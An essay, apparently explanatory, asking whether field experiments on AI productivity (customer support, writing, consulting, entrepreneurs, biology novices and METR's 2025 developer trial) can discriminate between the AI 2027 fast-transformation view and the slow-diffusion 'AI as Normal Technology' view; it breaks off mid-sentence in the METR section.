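# Field experiments on AI productivity as tests between fast-transformation and slow-diffusion views

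## The two views and what makes a result a test between them

Since about 2022, economists and computer scientists have run experiments to measure how much AI tools change what people get done at work. Typically, they give a tool to some workers, withhold it from others, and compare speed or quality. Other researchers follow payroll records, or ask firms which tools they use and what effect the tools had. The findings are useful to anyone deciding whether to buy the tools, but people also cite them in a larger argument about how quickly AI will change the economy. One camp expects radical change within about a decade, starting when AI takes over the research that produces better AI. The other expects the change to take several decades, as electrification did. Both camps cite the same experiments, so it is not obvious that the results favour either view.

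### Automated research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) sets out the fast-transformation view. The group expects AI to automate AI research and then to change the world radically within about a decade. It presents this view through a story about OpenBrain, an invented company that stands in for whichever laboratory leads the field. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group publishes as the AI Futures Project.

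In the story, AI becomes skilled at coding first. In mid-2025, AI agents (programs that carry out work of many steps with little supervision) look impressive in demonstrations but often fail in practice, though many companies find some use for them. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, because the more of its research it automates, the faster it can move. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. In January 2027, a new model comes close to the best human experts at research engineering, which means designing and implementing experiments. Its "research taste", the judgment of what to study next, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. Over the rest of 2027, the models close that gap and then surpass humans at every task. Progress accelerates through AI research feedback, in which AI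 speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further.

The date in the title is a less firm prediction than it appears. *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion post by a member of the team, places the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. A November 2025 note on the scenario's site explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI). After that, the forecast depends mainly on the feedback, and the authors thought the pace could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

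*AI 2027*'s account of the economy through 2026 matters most for testing the view on workplace data. That economy is still recognizably today's. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, but people who can manage teams of AIs do very well, and the US Department of Defense adopts AI slowly because of its procurement process. A 2025 trial in which office workers gained little from AI would therefore contradict almost nothing in the scenario.

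*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to the other camp, argues that the important adopters are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and employ people who are very good at using AI, so the obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals hardly apply to them. The reply estimates that the self-improvement loop will start in 2 to 10 years.

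### Diffusion in four stages

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published twelve days after the scenario, is the source of the slow-diffusion view. It argues that AI's effects will arrive over decades because adoption, not capability, limits them. "Normal" does not mean minor, since the paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Their argument starts from an older theory of how innovations spread. O'Reilly quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describing its four stages. The first, invention, improves what the models can do. The second, innovation, turns models into products, which is hard because people expect software to behave the same way every time and language models do not. In the third, early adoption, users learn what the product is good for, where it fails and how to work around those failures. The last, adaptation,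 takes longest because whole industries have to reorganize and sometimes laws have to change. Electric power is the standard precedent. Early attempts to electrify factories brought little advantage, and the large gains came only when owners realized they could distribute power to many small, specialized machines.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give for each stage an example, a kind of measurement and the things that hold it back.

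| Stage | Example | Measurement | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The last-mile problem; capable but unreliable models |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization of software | Economic indicators | Organizational change; laws and norms |

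Uplift is how much access to AI changes a worker's productivity. Some studies measure it as time per task and others as the value of the output, and the two measures can give different results. The table also shows why an uplift study is limited, since it tests a product, which is only the second stage. A large uplift in time per task shows that the tool is useful, but not whether the next two stages will take three years or thirty years.

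Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), who hold the slow-diffusion view, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that even if AI began to improve itself, better technical design could not remove most obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, because those obstacles lie outside the systems. They argue that AI has used up what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing, at a speed limited by the real world. Their favourite example is the self-driving car. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last, and the process took more than two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. On this view, the process took two decades because current systems learn poorly from limited data, a technical weakness that faster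 AI research might fix.

The two views seem to disagree mainly about how much real-world experience future AI systems will need. Productivity trials don't test this, because they measure how quickly people such as accountants work with existing chatbots.

Kapoor and Narayanan say explicitly that news about AI capabilities should not make their view more or less credible. They found it strange that readers adopted their view because they were disappointed with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and added that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either. They do name one exception, saying that the achievement of recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong.

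### The common ground of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Sayash Kapoor attended from the slow-diffusion side and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, from the fast-transformation side, along with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the wider group together to write up what they agreed on, and the magazine Asterisk published the result in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

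Both sides broadly agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exists. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, so that they can do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. In the period before such systems exist, people whose task is automated will probably be able to move to another. When AI automates part of AI research, a part it does not speed up becomes the bottleneck and limits the overall gain, so research accelerates, but not dramatically. Industries hand tasks over slowly as they come to trust the tools.

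Both sides also expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks soon, and thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 it would do so on every capability benchmark in the technical reports of the leading models of 2025. But neither side would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They disagree about the size of the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing a job well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. The *AI 2027* side thinks the gap is smaller and treats some of the benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

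The essay gives dates only for the *AI 2027* side. When that scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland and Larsen both said 2031. By November, their medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. They attributed the shift to events since publication and to improvements in their forecasting model. All the essay's authors could therefore agree that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world early that year would look much as it did when they wrote, though these three agreed "only barely".

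Narayanan and Kapoor offer no comparable year. Their original essay describes a "median outcome" without giving probabilities, and when the other side asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get a timeline from them and offered its own guess of something like 50 to 100 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's one firm commitment is that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade.

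### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The agreement has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants evidence before 2029. If both camps forecast the same next few years, then a result from those years cannot favour one of them by much. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of a result under one view divided by its probability under the other, and it tells a reader how far to move:

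odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader considers only these two views and finds them equally credible, so the odds are 1 to 1. A trial then produces a result that had a 30% chance of occurring if the fast-transformation view is right and a 20% chance if the slow-diffusion view is right. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 in favor of the fast view, and the reader's confidence in it rises only from 50% to 60%. If the probabilities had been 60% and 6%, the ratio would have been 10 and the reader's confidence would have risen to 91%.

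Several weak results can together make strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Five independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 7.6, which would take a reader from 50% to 88%. Five trials of the same generation of chatbot on similar office tasks are closer to one trial repeated, and should change a reader's view much less. The ratio also compares only these two views. If one camp gave a result a 3% chance and the other gave it 2%, the ratio is still 1.5, but a result that both camps thought nearly impossible should make a reader question both views.

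Neither camp assigned probabilities to the trials' results in advance, so someone has to estimate them from the texts. Two careful people could easily arrive at likelihood ratios of 1 and 1.5 for the same result, so ratios of that size are best treated as no evidence either way. A view can also accommodate a result, either because it gave the result a reasonable probability beforehand or because its proponents can explain the result afterwards without giving up a central claim. The second way deserves more suspicion, since an explanation is easy to produce once the result is known.

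A result can fit one view well without counting against the other. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed Derek Thompson's reading of the American economy in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay. Thompson, a journalist, pointed to average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. He concluded that the picture so far was what one would expect of a normal general-purpose technology. That was correct, but the *AI 2027* team had signed a statement six months earlier that also expected roughly this before strong AGI. *AI 2027* itself described a somewhat more eventful 2026, so the likelihood ratio may favour the slow view slightly, but it remains close to 1.

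A large ratio could come from evidence in two areas. The first is the speed of diffusion, where the camps disagree about the present as well as the future. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says AI is apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, against 11% a year earlier. The surveys asked different questions, and a better one could settle the matter. The second area is work inside the AI companies, where the fast view requires research as a whole to speed up, not only coding. But Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because benefits and risks come from deployment. The people who wrote the joint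 essay were themselves working on metrics to tell the two futures apart.

### Trials, intervals and comparisons over time

How much a result can count also depends on the study's design. The strongest common design is the randomized trial, in which chance decides who may use the AI tool, or for which tasks a given person may use it. This spreads skill, motivation and task difficulty across both groups, so any difference in the average outcome comes from the tool or from luck. If workers chose for themselves, the keen ones might pick the tool and would perhaps have done better anyway. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. Randomizing does not remove every selection effect. A trial of volunteers describes only people who volunteer, and if some participants leave halfway, those who remain in each group may no longer be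 comparable.

Randomization also doesn't show that a result holds beyond the people, tasks and version of the tool in the trial. AI models change within months and papers take longer to publish, so a supporter of the fast view can nearly always reply that the tool was out of date. This reply is often fair, so a disappointing trial of an old tool has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than readers might infer from its headline.

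Researchers report an estimate, such as a 30% cut in the time a task takes, with a confidence interval, which is a range around the estimate that reflects uncertainty due to chance. If they repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but this doesn't prove that there is none.

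The likelihood ratio depends on the width of the interval. As a hypothetical example, with numbers neither camp has proposed, suppose the fast view implied a 30% cut in task time and the slow view a 10% cut. If a trial finds a 30% cut, with an interval from 10% to 50%, and the errors are normally distributed, the ratio is about 7 to 1 in favor of the fast view. If a smaller trial finds the same 30% cut, but with an interval from a 10% increase in task time to a 70% cut, the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1.

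Economists cannot randomly assign AI to a whole economy, so when they study firms or occupations they often use a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change over time in an unexposed group from the change in a group exposed to AI. Suppose output per worker rises from 100 to 112 in firms that adopted AI, and from 100 to 108 in firms that did not. The estimated effect is 4 points, because the other 8 would probably have come anyway. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, output per worker would have risen equally in both groups. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before adoption, but not whether they would have stayed parallel afterwards without AI. Firms that adopt AI early may be growing faster for other reasons, such as better managers or more money to invest.

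### From the task to the economy

Most trials measure a task, while both views are about whole economies, and a gain on one task usually produces a smaller gain across the economy. If a worker spends a quarter of her week on a task that AI shortens by 30%, she saves 7.5% of her week. If she fills the freed time with the same mix of work, her output rises by about 8%. Even if AI did the task instantly, the rest of her work would still take three quarters of the week, so her output could rise by at most a third. The limit is higher when AI does more of her work. If AI did 90% of it instantly, her output could rise to at most ten times its old level, and with 99% the limit would be a hundred times. If no work were left for her to do, this limit would disappear.

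The same arithmetic explains how the two camps can agree about 2027 and disagree widely about 2040. Gains stay modest as long as people still have to do some of the necessary steps. The fast view expects AI to take over those steps too, first in AI research, while the slow view expects new ones to keep appearing, including specifying what AI should do and controlling it. A job may also be more than the sum of its tasks. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that projections instead show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

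A faster worker may spend the saved time resting or waiting for a colleague's approval, so the firm delivers nothing extra to customers. Firms that do gain may do so at their competitors' expense. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this happens in legal services and scientific research, where they think competition turns the gains into an arms race with little value for society.

AI's effect on the whole economy depends largely on the share of work hours in which people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which the study translated into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours gives 25% at both ends of the range. The estimate therefore implies a large gain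 in the hours when people use AI, and the total is small because those hours are few. Growth in American labour productivity often varies by more than this total gain from one year to the next, so a real gain of 25% per hour of use could be undetectable in the national statistics.

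## Trials in which novices gained more than experts

In the best-known early studies of AI at work, newer and weaker workers usually improved most, and in some studies the strongest did not improve at all. This narrowing of the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers when both use AI is called skill compression. The pattern was unusual, because earlier waves of computers had mostly raised the productivity and pay of people who were already skilled. A single study can't show whether AI will only lift beginners to the level of a good colleague or will eventually surpass that colleague too.

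### Customer support in 2020 and 2021

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells software to small businesses. Most worked in the Philippines and helped American business owners in chats that averaged 40 minutes. A new AI tool monitored each chat and gave the agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Agents could copy, edit or ignore the suggestions, and followed a little over a third of them.

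The tool's developer had further trained a model from OpenAI's GPT family on customer-support chats, labeled with how each chat ended and whether the company rated the agent a top performer. The economists describe the model only as a recent version of GPT. Most of the rollout took place between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, so the model must have belonged to the GPT-3 generation, about two years before ChatGPT.

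This work is a rollout study, although people often cite it as an experiment. Managers decided who got the tool and when. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour training session. Only two employees of the AI firm could teach it, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences, so access spread gradually. In the average team, 5% of agents had the tool in October 2020 and about 70% had it in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the staggered dates for a difference-in-differences comparison between agents who had the tool and agents who did not have it at the time.

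The agents whom managers chose to get the tool were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. When the economists compared each agent with his or her own earlier record and allowed for time in the job, the estimated gain fell from 24% to 15%. This method removes lasting differences in ability, but the estimate would still be too high if managers had picked agents who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, the economists replaced each agent's own start date with the date the tool first reached the agent's team, which a manager could less easily time to suit one person. The estimated effect grew. The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, but its records did not identify the control group. The economists could only compare 22 agents who had the tool with their other colleagues, and they found gains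 of a similar size.

In the main analysis, the tool raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 0.30, from an earlier average of 1.97. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The gain was therefore almost entirely in time per task, and the economists had no data on what the extra chats were worth to the company. The 2023 working paper reported an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novices. The version published in 2025 revised the average to 15%.

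The economists ranked agents by skill, combining speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months. The lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour once they had the tool. The top fifth handled slightly more chats an hour but resolved no more problems than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. When grouped by experience, agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, which took agents without it eight to ten months. Some agents rank low only because they have had a few bad months, and would recover without help. If luck explained the ranking, top agents should have slipped back after the rollout, but the economists checked and found no sign that they did.

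Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spread the habits of the best agents to the rest. Much of what those agents know is tacit knowledge, which people can use but not fully write down, such as how to calm an angry customer or which question to ask before guessing at the fault. A model can learn some of this from recorded chats. After the rollout, weaker agents changed their wording more than strong ones did, and the two groups' chats became more alike. Agents also kept part of their gain during software outages, when no suggestions appeared, so they had apparently learned something. For the top agents, the suggestions mostly repeated what they already did. Their small loss of quality may come from accepting a quick suggestion instead of thinking of something better.

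If this explanation is right, the tool had no obvious way to surpass the best agents, because it learned by imitating them. The economists warn that later versions could be worse at new problems if top agents stop writing original answers. To surpass the best agents, a model has to learn in some way besides imitating good examples, such as by trying solutions and checking whether they work.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a more recent field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which an AI assistant also caused problems for top agents by disrupting the way they worked. The assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days. Agents were apparently faster and more pleasant, but no better at solving the underlying problem.

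### Writing and consulting in 2023

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a trial in January and February 2023. They recruited 453 professionals with college degrees, including marketers, grant writers and managers, through a website for paid research. Each person did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. People from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

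ChatGPT cut the average time per task by 40%, from 27 minutes to 16, and raised quality by 18%. It also narrowed the gap in quality, because people who had done badly on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while people who had done well kept their grades. The time saved was about ten minutes at every level of skill. The correlation between grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 in the control group but 0.14 with ChatGPT, which means that the first grade was a much weaker predictor of the second. More people dropped out of the ChatGPT group, 11% against 6%, but the result held when Noy and Zhang adjusted for this difference.

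The participants' own skill mattered less to the results because they contributed little to the text. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting the tool's first output unedited, and most of those who edited spent less than two minutes doing so after pasting in the text. Noy and Zhang also had graders assess raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used the tool scored no higher on average than the raw output did. The tasks suited ChatGPT because they called for generic, persuasive prose and no knowledge of a particular firm. Two weeks later, many participants still did not use ChatGPT at work. About a third of these non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

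*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) tested a more capable model on a more selective group, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The trial randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to use it. All the consultants were early in their careers, so "weaker" and "stronger" here are relative to one another.

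About half the consultants completed 18 tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe, from listing concepts to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could handle such work. Consultants with GPT-4 scored about 30% higher for quality than those without it, or 34% higher if they also received the instruction, and reached the last task about 25% sooner. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task without AI improved most, but the top half also improved substantially. This comparison includes only consultants who had AI, so luck on the earlier task probably explains part of the narrowing between the two halves.

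The other half worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet looked complete but was misleading, and only a careful reading of interview notes led to the right brand. It was found by 84.5% of consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and only 60% of those with GPT-4 and the instruction. Graders nevertheless found the recommendations of consultants who used GPT-4 more persuasive, whether right or wrong. Other things being equal, consultants with a year or less at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to find the right brand than colleagues who had been there longer.

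The researchers picked the case because GPT-4 failed on it, so the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The study became a working paper in September 2023 and was published in a journal in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). By then GPT-4 was three years old, and a newer model might well solve the case.

### A model of who gains

Some simple arithmetic shows why compression is hard to interpret. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a person working with AI produces the average of what each would produce alone:

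output with AI = (own skill + AI skill) / 2

| | Without AI | With AI at skill 10 | With AI at skill 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Expert | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Gap | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In this model, people gain from an AI that is more skilled than they are and lose from one that is less skilled. With an AI at skill level 10, the novice gains and the expert loses, roughly as happened among the support agents. With an AI at 20, both gain. The gap between novice and expert halves in either case, so a researcher who measured only how much it narrowed would get the same result for both AIs, even though one is twice as skilled as the other.

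The equal weights are arbitrary, and the real ones vary by job. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, participants' own skill had almost no weight because they mostly handed in what ChatGPT had written. If that weight falls to zero, the gap between novices and experts disappears, and the employer no longer has a reason to pay a person for that part of the work.

Economists and computer scientists have built more careful versions. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) defines productivity compression as the gap between two workers without AI minus the gap with it. In the table, the compression is 3. The paper derives the customer-support result by assuming that the two workers are equally good at deciding what to do, that both are better at this than the AI, and that they differ only in how well they carry it out. AI then narrows the gap by helping them carry out the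 work. The derivation would not apply if the experts' advantage were in deciding what to do.

AI can also add a fixed amount to each worker's output or multiply it. Adding 4 raises a novice's output from 6 to 10 and an expert's from 12 to 16, so the expert's lead shrinks from 100% to 60%. Raising each worker's output by half gives 9 and 18, which leaves the lead at 100% and widens the gap from 6 to 9. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines both effects in one formula. With the values it uses, AI compresses differences between workers unless the multiplying part is more than twice as large as the fixed part, a ratio far beyond any in the existing experiments. The paper adds that AI can widen gaps on tasks that AI does badly.

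### When the pattern fails

The pattern reversed among small-business owners, whose work depends heavily on deciding what to do. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of a GPT-4 business adviser with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference apparently came from which advice they acted on. The averaging model cannot explain this, because it assumes that everyone gets the same help from the same AI. The trial also measured money earned, which is closer to the value of output than a grade or a count of chats.

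Novices do not always gain much either. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly gave half of 153 laboratory novices access to the leading models of mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main set of laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with both no effect and a doubling. The researchers point to hands-on tacit knowledge, which on-screen tests don't capture. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

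The most striking report of gains for top workers should not count as evidence for either view. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint posted by an MIT doctoral student in late 2024, reported that the best researchers in a company's laboratory nearly doubled their output with an AI tool for discovering materials, while the bottom third gained little. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn.

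Novices can also lose work to a tool that helps them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues of about 3 million job postings on a freelance platform from January 2021 to September 2023, which found that demand for novices fell even for skills that AI complements. In online design contests, AI displaced less skilled designers, while better ones remained in the more complex contests. A client who can get passable work directly from a chatbot has less reason to hire a beginner, even if the chatbot would improve the beginner's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised this possibility for call centres but had no wage or hiring data to test it.

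### Coding agents and experienced developers

A support agent or a writer receives text from the AI and decides whether to use it. With a coding agent, the developer sets a goal, the program works through many steps, and the developer then judges a large amount of finished code. Knowing what to ask for and spotting errors may matter more here, which could shift the advantage back to experienced people. Company trials of Copilot, an older assistant that suggests code as the developer types, mostly found larger gains for juniors than for seniors.

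The best-known evidence of a shift is *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), a study of the code editor Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago. It found that more experienced developers accepted the agent's work at higher rates and were more likely to plan before asking for code. These findings are only indirect evidence about productivity, since developers can accept code quickly and repair it later, or accept more because they pick tasks that suit the agent.

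Smaller studies suggest what experience might contribute. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an observational study by Kumar and colleagues of 19 developers using Cursor. Some tried to delegate a whole task to the agent, while others split it into parts and worked through them with the agent. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked tacit knowledge, such as what an expert knows about a particular project. Experienced developers can supply this knowledge, but only if they notice that it is missing.

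*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99. Of those surveyed, 35 valued agents for speeding up their work, and 67 mentioned aspects of software quality they wanted to protect. The study had no beginners for comparison, and the survey answers are developers' own impressions, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had saved them time.

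Even proof that AI agents help experienced developers more than novices would not show whether the fast-transformation or the slow-diffusion view is right. Under both views, people who are good at directing AI will prosper for a time. They differ on how long that advantage will last.

### Where the crossing point goes

On the fast-transformation view, the crossing point rises above the skill of the best people in one kind of mental work after another. For research taste, *AI 2027* places most of that rise within a single year. Under the averaging model, the scenario's AI in January 2027 would improve the judgment of only the weakest quarter of the company's researchers and worsen everyone else's. By the end of the year, the AI would improve the judgment of all of them.

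The slow-diffusion view is also consistent with the crossing point rising quickly on tasks that fit in a prompt. On this view, returns to expertise should last because much of a job does not fit in a prompt. Experts know their firm and its customers, and some of that knowledge comes only from doing the work. When AI can do one part of a job well, people move to parts where experience still matters.

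Both views gave a fair probability to novices gaining more than experts from the models of 2020 to 2023. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the result does little to favor either view. A supporter of the fast view can say that the tools had surpassed novices and were approaching the level of experts. On the slow view, the tools gave novices what good workers already knew and had little to offer beyond that.

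Arranged by model, the three main studies seem to favour the fast view slightly:

| Study | Model | Stronger workers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | GPT-3 generation | Slightly faster, slightly lower quality |
| Noy and Zhang, writing | GPT-3.5 | Faster, same quality |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, product development | GPT-4 | Higher quality |

The crossing point appears to rise with each generation of model, but the tasks changed too. The top support agents had months or years of practice with one company's product, and their results came from ordinary working days. The consultants had about an hour and a half to invent a shoe for a fictional company, so they had little specialized knowledge to give up by relying on GPT-4. The same model made consultants perform worse on the brand case.

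To show that the crossing point is moving, researchers would have to hold the work constant. They could give the same tasks to new groups of workers every year, with the newest model, and record the skill level at which AI stops helping. Each round would need a group without AI, so that luck on the first measurement is not mistaken for a narrowing gap between novices and experts. It would also need answers from the AI alone. If people with AI do no better than the AI by itself, as in Noy and Zhang's trial, their skill no longer adds anything to that task.

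The choice of tasks would determine whether such a series could separate the views. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, observes that models improve sharply in areas where a computer can check the answer. Both camps expect AI to overtake experts in those areas, so another such result would have a ratio near 1. Feedback is slow and ambiguous in research taste, managing a client and running a business. If the crossing point passed the best people in several of these fields within a few years, as the fast view predicts, that would be hard to explain on the slow view.

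Experiments on fixed tasks cannot show whether the work itself changes, as it should if the slow-diffusion view is right. A second series of studies would follow real jobs and measure how much more workers with ten years' experience achieve than workers with one year, when both have the same AI. If the fast-transformation view is right, this gap should shrink in more and more jobs and stay small, and the AI alone should eventually match both groups. If the slow-diffusion view is right, the gap may shrink when a tool arrives but should widen again as the job shifts to what the tool cannot do. The series would have to run for several years, because a smaller gap in the first year after a new tool arrives would fit both views.

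## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI

If AI helps weaker workers most, it should help least when experts do work they know well. In the first half of 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers doing such work. They took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they believed it had.

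METR told the developers it recruited that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research and so start a feedback loop. The trial is therefore relevant to the first step of the fast-transformation view, although the developers were not working inside an AI company.

### Sixteen developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. METR looked for them through professional contacts, online forums and the contributor lists of popular projects. Of the 51 people who filled in a first survey, it kept about 20 who knew their project well and had time to take part. A few then dropped out, and METR excluded one for widespread cheating.

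The projects were large and mature, with an average age of about ten years and an average of 1.1 million lines of code. One was scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and had made 1,500 commits, or saved sets of changes, to it.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It could have offered a bonus for each finished task, but developers might then have split up their tasks or accepted lower quality. Hourly pay gave them no reason to hurry, but this applied equally to tasks done with and without AI.

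### Tasks first, then the coin flip

Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split longer jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. (It assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method, and leaving them out hardly changes the result.) The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and spent an average of two hours on each.

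On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. METR gave them subscriptions to Cursor Pro, the paid version of the Cursor code editor, and a short live training session. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were then among the best available. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. On the other tasks, they could not use AI but could still use a search engine.

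Participants reported their working time before and after another developer reviewed their code, so the total includes repairs that the reviewer asked for. They also recorded their screens, which let METR check their reported hours and whether they followed the rules on AI use. METR found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden. Where AI was allowed, developers used none in about a sixth of the recordings METR analysed, so the trial measures the effect of allowing AI, which may differ from the effect of using it. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recording and 24% by the developers' own reports, so misreported hours are unlikely to explain it.

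Earlier field studies of coding tools had counted lines of code, commits or submitted changes, which can all rise without any gain in productivity. Suppose that with AI a developer fixes a bug in 150 lines instead of 100, and submits the fix in three parts instead of one. Both counts rise, but the project still has only one bug fixed. METR avoided this problem by setting the list of tasks before the coin flip and timing each task to completion. This order also stopped developers from saving the easy tasks for AI and kept the coin flip from influencing their forecasts.

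Even with a written task, developers had some freedom in how much to do. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast time when they could use AI. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16) or wordier code, but some of it may have been extra work. The design also doesn't capture task substitution, since a fixed list leaves out work that developers would start only because AI had made it easy.

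### From completion times to 19%

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

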